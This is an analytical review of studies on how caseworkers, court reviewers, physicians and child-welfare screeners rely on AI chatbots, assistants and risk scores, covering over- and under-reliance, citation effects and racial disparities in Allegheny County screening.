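Break-even accuracy = loss from a wrong suggestion ÷ (loss from a wrong suggestion + gain from a right one)

Across all 35 questions, a chatbot needs to be right only about 36% of the time to raise average accuracy, which explains why even the worst chatbots in the trial helped. On easy questions, it needs to be right about 81% of the time. An agency might therefore want staff to use a chatbot only for difficult questions, but a caseworker who is confident in a wrong answer won't recognise the question as difficult.

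The figures for easy questions are uncertain because only four questions counted as easy. Sorting the questions by difficulty also exaggerates the contrast between easy and hard ones. On average, only about 16 caseworkers answered each question without suggestions, so some questions probably counted as easy because those few people happened to do well on them. The true unaided accuracy on such questions would be lower than 75%, and the loss from a wrong suggestion smaller, though this effect is unlikely to account for a fall of 45 points. For hard questions, the same effect would make the gain from a right suggestion look too large.

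### Wrong suggestions followed and right suggestions ignored

A caseworker with a chatbot can make a mistake by following a wrong suggestion or by ignoring a right one. In this trial, anyone who departed from a right suggestion chose a wrong answer, so the results show how often caseworkers rejected right suggestions. This *false-alarm rate* was about 21% across all questions. The *detection rate* is harder to work out. Caseworkers answered correctly after 18.5% of wrong suggestions, but because there were more than two options, others may have noticed the error without knowing the right answer and picked a different wrong one.

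The next table shows estimates of how much each kind of shortfall contributed. It assumes that caseworkers answered 18.5% of questions correctly after a wrong suggestion, regardless of their chatbot's overall accuracy. This is a reasonable approximation because Gosciak and colleagues found that overall accuracy made almost no difference once they had accounted for whether each suggestion was right.

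| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 after wrong suggestions | Wrong answers per 100 after right suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57.1% | 30 | 13 |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73.2% | 11 | 16 |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76.3% | 2 | 22 |

Most of the caseworkers' wrong answers came after wrong suggestions when the chatbot was least accurate, but nearly all came after correct suggestions they had rejected when it was most accurate. Caseworkers rejected roughly a fifth of correct suggestions at every level of accuracy, so this shift happened because better chatbots gave them more correct suggestions to reject, not because they became more suspicious.

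Other results suggest that caseworkers could not judge the chatbot's quality. They followed a similar share of suggestions whether the chatbot was good or bad. When they later estimated how many suggestions had been right, the correlation between their estimates and the actual number was 0.04, close to zero. The best predictor of whether someone would follow a suggestion was how often they had followed earlier ones.

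Caseworkers' accuracy rises with the chatbot's at first, starts to lag when the chatbot is around 80% accurate, and levels off above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap at high chatbot accuracy the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%.

The evidence that caseworkers' accuracy levels off as the chatbot improves is weaker. If people reject a fifth of right suggestions and are seldom right after a wrong one, their accuracy will rise in a straight line by about 0.6 points for each point of chatbot accuracy, falling further behind the chatbot without levelling off. Such a line would rise by nearly 7 points between the middle and top groups, while the caseworkers' accuracy rose by 3. But the middle group had only 17 caseworkers, and the margin of error on the 3-point rise is about 7.5 points either way, so the results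 fit either a straight line or a plateau.

The researchers attribute the unused suggestions to a lack of trust, and they consider them a much larger problem than wrong suggestions because chatbots are likely to improve. Caseworkers did underestimate the chatbots somewhat, believing on average that 76% of suggestions were right when 86% were. But raising their trust would probably make them accept more wrong suggestions too, since they had so little ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, more trust would shift their criterion without improving their sensitivity.

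Average accuracy would still go up, because the chatbot was more accurate than the caseworkers using it at every level shown in the table. But the two shortfalls aren't equivalent, because the chatbot leaves a client worse off when it leads a caseworker to abandon a right answer, but not when the caseworker ignores a right suggestion. A chatbot may also give the same wrong answer to every caseworker who asks about a rule, whereas caseworkers working alone are less likely to all get that rule wrong.

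The trial also provides little evidence about rare errors. The 51 caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots saw 49 wrong suggestions between them, all on the same three questions. A single session of 45 questions could not show whether people become less watchful as they get used to a tool.

### What multiple-choice questions leave out

In the trial, each multiple-choice question came with a card giving the client's age, disability status, employment and citizenship. In an office, the caseworker has to realise that age or disability affects a medical deduction, and then ask about it. If they don't, the chatbot may correctly answer a question that doesn't fit the client's case.

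The caseworker also has to ask the chatbot the question. Gosciak and colleagues tested a real chatbot built by Nava, a company that develops technology for public services, on the questions from their trial. It answered 85% of them correctly in multiple-choice form but only 76% when they removed the options. Many of the failed answers focused on minor details and never resolved the question. Caseworkers in the trial did not face this problem because they saw hand-picked suggestions, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may overstate the benefits.

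In the trial, caseworkers also could not check an answer or tell a client that they would find out and call back. In their usual work, more than 60% said that they use Google at least once a day to answer clients' questions, and others consult colleagues or policy manuals. The experiment therefore measured whether people can spot an error from memory. Like the Dutch vignettes, it did not measure whether they would look for one. Nava's chatbot cites passages from policy documents, but the suggestions in the trial had no citations. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations improve accuracy.

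Mistakes in the trial also had no consequences for anyone. About 37% of the caseworkers failed a difficult attention check halfway through. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too, and excluding them hardly changed the results. A multiple-choice score also counts every mistake equally. In practice, a client who is wrongly told that a deduction doesn't apply may receive a smaller benefit, while one who is wrongly told that they are ineligible may never apply, and so never receive a decision they could appeal.

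### The chatbot in use

Nava's chatbot also went through a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report that about 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined during the pilot. It was higher at sites where staff took an active part in training and managers kept encouraging them, and at sites that handled many clients quickly.

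Caseworkers in the trial saw a suggestion with every question, but those in the pilot had to open the chatbot themselves. A caseworker who never opens it misses all of its correct answers. False-alarm rates don't capture this kind of under-reliance, because the caseworker has seen no advice to reject.

Low use does not necessarily mean low trust. Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) lists reasons why people stopped. Some needed the tool only once or twice a month and forgot that it existed. Others felt that they already knew the answer, preferred official websites, or wanted details of local shelters and hotlines, which the chatbot did not have. Some feared that its rules were out of date, which is a reason to distrust it. In the trial, just under half of the caseworkers said that at least once a week they meet a question they can't answer, so many of them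 may need only about one prompt a week.

Chen and colleagues also report that the chatbot improves accuracy by an estimated 40%. That estimate comes from the trial and appears to be relative, since a rise from 49% to 70% is an increase of about 43%. It averages results over accuracy levels the researchers chose, and more than half of the caseworkers with suggestions had an almost perfect chatbot. The group whose chatbots were closest to Nava's in accuracy gained 24 percentage points, but they too had hand-picked suggestions and did not have to write prompts. The pilot's own results on whether the chatbot made the work less burdensome were inconclusive because too few people took part and answered the final survey.

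### Unemployment claims in Colorado

Much casework can't be checked against a set of correct answers. In Colorado, for example, adjudicators decide whether people who have left a job qualify for unemployment benefits. When the worker and the employer give conflicting or incomplete accounts, the adjudicator sends one or both of them follow-up questions. Good questions bring out the facts that decide the claim, but experts may disagree about which of two sets of questions is better.

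*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an AI assistant for this task. The researchers, based at Stanford University, developed the assistant with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. It suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker had fallen asleep on a night shift. It then drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator selected, and the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to them.

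Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator alternated weeks with and without the assistant, with the starting condition chosen at random. In this *crossover* design, each person serves as their own comparison, which suits a small group whose members differ widely in skill. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the assistant and two without, and the trial produced 788 drafts.

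The researchers used expert preferences instead of an answer key. Six people from the department's quality assurance team and senior management compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and judged which would be better to send to a real recipient, without knowing who or what had written each one. Their 1,598 comparisons also included the questionnaires the department had originally sent and drafts by the assistant unedited by adjudicators.

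| Comparison | Preference | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with assistant or adjudicator alone | No clear difference | 750 |
| Adjudicator with assistant or assistant alone | Adjudicator with assistant, strongly | 202 |
| Adjudicator alone or original questionnaire | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% | 105 |
| Assistant alone or original questionnaire | Assistant 54%, original 31% | 90 |

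The assistant did not measurably improve the adjudicators' drafts, and it saved them an average of only four seconds, a difference well within chance. Adjudicators with the assistant asked slightly more questions, an average of 4.3 compared with 3.8. All eight still rated it as useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, so a satisfaction survey alone would have led the department to conclude that the assistant worked.

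Comparing the drafts only with the original questionnaires would have been misleading too. The assessors tended to prefer the assistant's unedited drafts to the originals, although with 90 comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. But they also preferred what the adjudicators wrote without the assistant during the trial to the originals. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, since the department had not chosen them at random, or may have had more time and a clearer display of the file. People may also take more care when they know researchers are studying them (the *Hawthorne effect*). The weeks without the assistant let the researchers separate its effect from these influences.

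The assistant may have helped some adjudicators more than others. Two said it often led them to topics they would have missed, and the assessors strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their unassisted drafts were worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the assistant. Magesh and colleagues infer that such a tool could make decisions more consistent and help less experienced staff. However, the result comes from only two people, and the researchers grouped adjudicators by their survey answers rather than their experience. A trial with newly hired adjudicators would directly test whether the tool helps less experienced staff.

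Magesh and colleagues also report no evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance. Adjudicators sent the assistant's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it only 1% of the time. The assessors preferred the edited versions, but the amount of editing, like an acceptance rate, does not show whether the advice was good. An adjudicator who improves the wording of a bad draft may still miss the question that would have decided the claim.

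The method from Los Angeles could fill this gap even though there is no single correct questionnaire. Experts could agree on a topic that the questions for a particular claim must cover, such as whether the worker reported a safety problem before quitting. The researchers could then remove that topic from some of the assistant's drafts and compare how many adjudicators put it back with how many include it when they write the questions themselves.

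## AI-assisted review of debt judgments in Los Angeles

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking the paperwork in debt lawsuits, which they had designed with judges and attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The researchers in Colorado had no answer key because experts could disagree about which questions to send. Debt paperwork is more clear-cut because the law lists what the file must contain. But nobody keeps a record of the right answers, and a court's past decisions may be mistaken, so Worledge and colleagues built their own answer key for the test.

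If a person sued over a debt does not respond in time, the plaintiff can ask for a *default judgment*, which orders the defendant to pay without a trial. Many plaintiffs are debt buyers, firms that buy unpaid debts from the original lender. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2014), which advises California's legislature, explains that defendants tend to represent themselves and often do not know whether or how to respond, particularly if they never learned that a debt buyer had bought their debt.

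Courts normally rely on the other side to point out a missing document or an expired deadline. In a default case the other side is absent, so court staff have to find these problems themselves. Staff at the Los Angeles court receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages. At that speed, 30,000 requests would take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job.

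The researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024. The court had granted judgment in all of them. In 4%, a major defect, such as a lawsuit filed too late, should have prevented any judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% it should have required the plaintiff to amend the paperwork first. Worledge and colleagues infer that Los Angeles may issue over a thousand erroneous judgments a year. This estimate is plausible but imprecise, because 4% of 188 is only seven or eight cases. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 8%, or 600 to 2,400 cases a year if all 30,000 requests resemble the sample.

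### Building an answer key

A practising lawyer led the writing of detailed guidelines for assessing the judgments, and the team revised them several times with the court's judges and research attorneys. The team needed a separate standard because using the court's own decisions as ground truth would have counted all 188 judgments as correct. The guidelines cover seven requirements, each split into smaller questions. For the last payment, for example, a reader checks whether the complaint gives a date, whether sworn evidence supports it, and whether the plaintiff sued within four years of that date. A file fails the requirement if any answer is no.

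Law students working as research assistants took an average of 14 minutes to answer the questions for each case. Two of them first worked independently, and the table shows how often they agreed.

| Requirement | What the file must show | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | The date, with sworn evidence, no more than four years before the lawsuit | 88% | 0.60 |
| Charge-off balance | The amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt, with sworn evidence | 92% | 0.50 |
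| Debtor's address | The name and last address the lender had, with sworn evidence | 95% | 0.77 |
| Chain of title | Every later buyer of the debt, with sworn evidence | 97% | 0.65 |
| Consistency | A request for no more than the complaint asked for | 90% | 0.61 |
| Agreement to the debt | A contract, or a statement showing use of the account | 100% | – |
| Sworn declaration | A statement under penalty of perjury by someone who knows the records | 100% | – |

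Raw agreement is flattering when almost every file passes. Two people who each marked 91% of files as satisfactory at random would agree about 84% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the charge-off balance, that gives (0.92 − 0.84) ÷ (1 − 0.84), or 0.50, meaning that the annotators achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. By the usual convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. (No kappa exists for the last two requirements, because the annotators passed every file.)

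Worledge and colleagues thought these figures could be improved, so they had a third person annotate every case and took the majority answer. This removes many individual mistakes, but the majority can still be wrong if two annotators make the same one. Because defects are rare, even a few disagreements matter. The first two annotators disagreed about the charge-off balance in roughly 15 of the 188 cases, about the same as the number of cases expected to have a defective balance.

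A majority vote also cannot settle what the law requires. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which limit the use of second-hand evidence. If they adopt it, some files that now pass could become defective, and the researchers would have to revise the answer key.

### Recommendations with citations

The Default Assistant answers the same small questions as the annotators. It converts the case file to text and, for each question, retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then picks out passages and tables that relate to the question. A program searches for each of them in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer sees the quoted text below the explanation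 and can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

This order of work prevents the assistant from citing a passage that does not exist, but a cited passage may still be irrelevant, or another page may contradict it. Citations are also less useful when the assistant reports that a document is missing, since no quotation can prove that and the reviewer has to search the file to check.

### What the trial found

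The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups had the full files and the same on-screen checklist. The analysis compares 204 case reviews from each group.

Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 25.9% less time on each, about 37 seconds instead of 49. The table gives accuracy for each requirement. The column for approving everything is calculated from the number of defects.

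| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Approving everything | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 78% | 88% | 87% | 84% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 92% | 89% | 91% | 31% |
| Consistency | 18 | 90% | 91% | 93% | 91% | 24% |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 86% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 30% |
| Chain of title | 6 | 88% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 18% |
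| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 95% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 30% |
| All seven | 89 | 88% | 94% | 93% | 94% | 26% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant for the last payment date, the charge-off balance and the debtor's address. To check any of these, a reviewer has to search several pages for a particular fact, and a citation shortens the search. The time savings were significant for every requirement except the chain of title and agreement to the debt.

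About 94% of the requirements were satisfied, so a reviewer who approved everything without opening a file would have been about as accurate as the students with the assistant. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether reviewers are catching defects. The two kinds of error can be roughly counted from the published rates for each requirement.

| | Defects found (of 89) | Valid requirements wrongly rejected (of 1,339) | Total errors |
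|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 67 | 145 | 167 |
| Students with assistant | 75 | 77 | 91 |
| Approving everything | 0 | 0 | 89 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. Students alone wrongly rejected about two valid requirements for every defect they found, while those with the assistant wrongly rejected about one. Whether either ratio is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. After a rejection, the plaintiff may have to amend the complaint, serve it again and start over, and the court reviews the same case repeatedly, according to *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (Schwartz, 2026), a California judge's column on court technology. A missed defect can leave someone paying a debt that the plaintiff sued over too late or could not prove. Most people would probably consider that worse. If it is even a little worse, the students with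 the assistant did better than approving everything would have. Students alone did better than approving everything only if a missed defect is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

There is little evidence about the most serious defects, because only 11 of the 204 reviews involved one that should have prevented judgment. Students found eight of these without the assistant and nine with it. The only large improvement in finding defects was in the 18 reviews that called for a lower amount, where students found 11 without the assistant and 17 with it. Of the 44 cases that needed amendment, they found 38 without the assistant and 39 with it.

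Results for single requirements can also change when a few cases are removed. In an earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the share of charge-off defects that students found appeared to fall with the assistant, from 82% to 76%. In the later version, which uses 188 of the original 200 cases, it rises from 79% to 86%. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that AI-supported review can cut errors by 53% and time by 33%, figures that apparently come from the earlier version. Those were the largest statistically significant reductions for a single requirement. Across all requirements, errors fell by about 40% and time by 26%.

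### Estimating over-reliance without a first answer

Students with the assistant saw its recommendation from the start, as court staff would, so they gave no earlier answer that could show whether it changed their minds. Worledge and colleagues instead took the cases in which the assistant was wrong about a requirement and compared how often students with and without it judged that requirement correctly. If the students without it did better, the wrong advice had probably done harm.

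By this measure, students showed some over-reliance. For most requirements, those who saw a wrong recommendation did slightly worse than those who saw none, a difference of only a few cases per requirement. They still answered correctly in most cases where the assistant was wrong. Correct recommendations improved students' answers by a larger margin, so average accuracy rose.

The comparison gives only a net effect. Suppose that six of ten students who receive a wrong recommendation answer correctly, while eight of ten comparable students answer correctly without advice. Two students may have given up a right answer, or four may have done so while two others, who would have been wrong on their own, opened the cited page and noticed the problem. Both possibilities produce the same totals, so the researchers cannot tell which students were misled. They also cannot calculate relative self-reliance,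 which requires knowing who was right at first.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw AI advice. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI system's answers with passages from its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a net gain of 87 correct answers. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. An experiment that only compared two groups could have found the net gain but not the 23 new errors. The drawback of recording first answers is that some physicians may have improved simply because they considered each question twice.

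In the Los Angeles trial, "catching" an error means only that a student judged a requirement correctly despite wrong advice. The student may have examined the citation and rejected it, or may have barely looked at the advice. Because one failed question fails the whole requirement, a student could also be right that a requirement failed but for the wrong reason.

Under-reliance appears in the totals too. The assistant alone made about 100 errors. Students caught most of them but still made about 91 errors, at least 40 or so of which must have come from rejecting correct recommendations. This may be why students with the assistant were barely more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

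### From law students to court staff

Court attorneys have often handled hundreds of these cases, while the students were new to them. Experience might help attorneys recognise a suspicious recommendation, but it might also get them into the habit of approving files. Worledge and colleagues argue that students were suitable participants because the court is considering giving this work to law clerks, who are often recent graduates.

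The researchers consider the trial a conservative test because the students without the assistant had a checklist and ten minutes per case, which probably made them better than court staff at finding defects. With only four minutes, they might have missed more, increasing the assistant's advantage. But reviewers in a hurry might also stop opening the citations. Even with the assistant, the students spent slightly over four minutes on the seven requirements, so reviewers working at the court's usual speed would have to skip or rush some checks.

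If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. Since most requirements were satisfied, this made many unanswered questions count as correct, but any defect the student had not reached counted as missed. The slower group was more likely to be affected. Some of the assistant's apparent benefit in finding defects could therefore come from students finishing more files rather than judging them better, though finishing more files would also be useful to a court.

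Of the 92 requests that the researchers sampled, six had major defects, and the court rejected none of the six. Students without the AI assistant found about three-quarters of all defects. This isn't a fair comparison, because the students and the court differed in many ways, and the students also rejected many valid requirements. Still, a checklist and more time might explain more of the gap between the court and the AI-assisted students than the AI does, and a court could try those first. Reviewing 30,000 requests at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours instead of 2,000.

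Worledge and colleagues also tested the assistant for bias by replacing defendants' names with names that suggest a particular race or gender. Its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The test covered only the assistant, so it does not rule out selective adherence by the people using it.

A year-long study planned at the court could show whether reliance changes as staff get used to the tool. Stanford University (2026) has also announced real-world tests of AI error checks in the court's eviction cases. Schwartz warns that a court-wide tool, like the caseworkers' chatbot, could repeat the same mistake in many cases.

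### Do citations help people check?

Explanations often make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. Worledge and colleagues expected citations to work differently, because a reviewer can check a quotation against the file but has nothing to check a fluent argument against.

Some experiments support them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

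| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The Default Assistant, however, combines citations with an explanation, and in this experiment people agreed with wrong answers about as often when they had both as when they had neither.

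*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to the court's. Its 162 participants checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles, and 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation. The last two columns are calculated from the group averages.

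| Support | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers detected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

People shown explanations missed most of the errors, while those shown source paragraphs caught most of them and took less time than people shown the full article. But the paragraphs also led people to reject more right answers. d' was roughly 1.8 to 2.0 in all three groups, so they were about equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones. They differed in how much doubt they needed before rejecting an answer. Source passages may therefore make reviewers more sceptical without improving their ability to spot errors.

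Citations also don't help a reviewer who doesn't read them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants checked citations for only about 10% of the answers that had them. Citations still raised trust, even when the researchers had picked them at random from other people's questions.

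In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that people often ignore external links but make more use of evidence within the interface. In the fact-checking experiment with one-click documents, for example, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). The Default Assistant's on-screen quotations are closer to that design than to a list of links.

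Reading a citation can still mislead, since a passage about the right disease can easily seem to support the wrong diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each cited passage supported the system's answer. When the system was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a passage supported it. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they had already changed their minds.

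Debt files are less prone to this problem because the cited page is often itself the evidence the law requires. A reviewer can check whether the complaint gives a payment date by reading the cited sentence. Checking the chain of title takes more reasoning, since the reviewer has to connect several sales of the same debt. Students found three of six defects in the chain of title, with or without the assistant.

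The trial cannot isolate the effect of citations, because students saw either a recommendation with an explanation and quotations, or none of these. A third group given recommendations without quotations would show what the quotations add. Chanda and colleagues propose a further test that pairs both right and wrong advice with passages that support it, contradict it or only concern the same topic.

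## Child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County

For about a year and a half, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, caused child-welfare call screeners to see wrong risk scores for children who might be in danger. Researchers can give people wrong advice in an experiment, but no agency would deliberately do so in cases like these. The county let researchers study its records, which show how the screeners responded to wrong advice in real cases.

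Allegheny County receives about 15,000 calls a year from people worried about a child (Allegheny County, 2025). Many calls are about a family's need, such as housing, and not about abuse. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations. For the rest, which are mostly about neglect, staff can *screen in* the report, which sends an investigator to the family's home, or *screen it out*. Screening out a report can leave a child in danger, but investigations are intrusive and can end with a court removing a child from home.

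### What the tool predicts and what screeners see

Since August 2016, staff have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model that uses county records of a family's past contact with child welfare, the courts, the jail and other services. For each child, the first version estimated the chance of being reported again within two years if the county screened the report out, and the chance of entering foster care within two years if the county screened it in. Each estimate became a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score for any child in the report. In an example from *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), one child has scores of 1 and 15, another has scores of 10 and 3, and the screen would show 15.

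A call screener gathers information, assesses the family and recommends a decision before running the tool. A supervisor then reads the report with the score and makes the final decision. If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still screen out the report, but had to document the reasons. Supervisors screened out 21% of the children with this label.

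The best-known studies examine decisions from 2016 to 2018 and describe a version of the tool that the county no longer uses. According to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, the current version predicts only removal from home. For the highest scores, staff see a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number, and they still need a supervisor's approval to screen out the report. A "Low Risk Protocol" recommends screening out reports with low scores and no young children, and staff can depart from that recommendation without approval. Allegheny County's analytics website described the tool as in use in 2025, and the 2026 paper describes it in the present tense.

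### When the displayed score was wrong

The fault affected the database searches that supplied the tool with a family's history. Some searches returned zero for families who did have a record, so the tool calculated their scores from incomplete information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with corrected scores calculated afterwards. The fault created a *natural experiment*, in which an accident or outside event changes conditions for some cases and not others, much as an experimenter would.

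The researchers examined 11,802 reports from the tool's first 17 months, leaving out those in which staff had no choice or saw no score. Most displayed scores were the same as the corrected score or close to it. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The two rates would have been the same if staff had followed the displayed scores blindly.

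The evidence that staff resisted scores that were too high is weaker. They screened in 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones. If between a tenth and a third of the labels were wrong, d' would be about 0.3, compared with about 1.5 for the invented reviewer A. Below the top band of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear difference in how staff responded to scores that were too high and scores that were correct.

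Later investigations suggest that staff were responding to real problems when they screened in reports with scores that were too low. Investigators, who do not see the score, decided that more than half of these families in the 11 to 15 band needed services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that band.

Staff could notice such problems because they had information besides the score. They had heard the allegation and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The caseworkers in the food-assistance trial, by contrast, had to judge the chatbot's answers from memory.

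However, staff may not have recognised any score as faulty. Screeners who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, because they too would have screened in families with worrying histories more often. Among reports that should have been mandatory screen-ins, staff screened in about the same share whatever score the tool showed, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The natural experiment therefore shows that staff did not blindly follow the tool, but it doesn't show whether they caught its errors or ignored it.

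De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared decisions before and after the tool arrived. Before, staff screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label. This rose to 71% once the tool was in use. If the rate was about as high when the fault hid the label, something other than the label must have caused some of the rise. For example, staff may have started to read the records more closely.

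The corrected scores also have a weakness, because the researchers calculated them after some records had changed, including records of who was suspected of harming the child. An investigation can produce such changes, so some scores may look too low partly because the county investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault. Even a corrected score, which is what the model should have displayed, can be wrong about a child. In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) replaced "erroneous" in the title with "misestimated".

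*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screeners, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without a tool. This closer agreement isn't necessarily over-reliance, but an agency with high turnover can't assume that future staff will check scores as its first users did.

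### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made using the tool with a hypothetical policy of letting the tool decide alone, which would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more. The gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in was 20 percentage points under the hypothetical policy and 9 points under the staff's decisions.

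The county then told the researchers that it had used different data for its own analysis because some of the child identifiers in their dataset contained errors. It sent them a new dataset, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with it. The table uses the new figures.

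| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main result still holds, since the gap is wider under either version of the tool alone than under the staff. The size of the gap depends on the chosen policy. Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 partly because it would screen in about as many children as the staff did. In the new data, that threshold would screen in about 59% of Black and white children, compared with 47% under the staff.

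A smaller gap also does not prove that staff were correcting the tool's mistakes. Reversing 30% of the threshold policy's decisions at random would reduce the gap from 17.9 points to 7.2, almost exactly the gap the staff achieved. In the original data, staff departed from that policy for more than a third of children.

Measuring accuracy could help to separate good judgment from chance, but the result reversed when the researchers repeated the analysis with new data. The tool alone was more accurate than the staff in the first analysis (51.0% to 46.5%) and less accurate in the second (48.4% to 50.4%), and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They had counted a screen-in as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months. Both outcomes depend partly on the decision itself, because the county is less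 likely to remove a child from a family it has not investigated, and nobody can observe what would have happened after the opposite decision.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never intended to use it without staff. They instead compared 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool's introduction. They estimate that the tool narrowed a 10.9-point gap in screening by 3.3 points. Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation. The overall gap widened again in later years, though the reduction among the highest-risk reports lasted.

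These findings are compatible, since giving staff the tool may have narrowed the gap somewhat, while removing the staff would have widened it. But the reduction was largest among the highest-risk reports, where the tool recommends an investigation by default and staff need approval to override that recommendation. The benefit there seems to have come from limiting staff discretion, which complicates the idea that discretion protects Black families.

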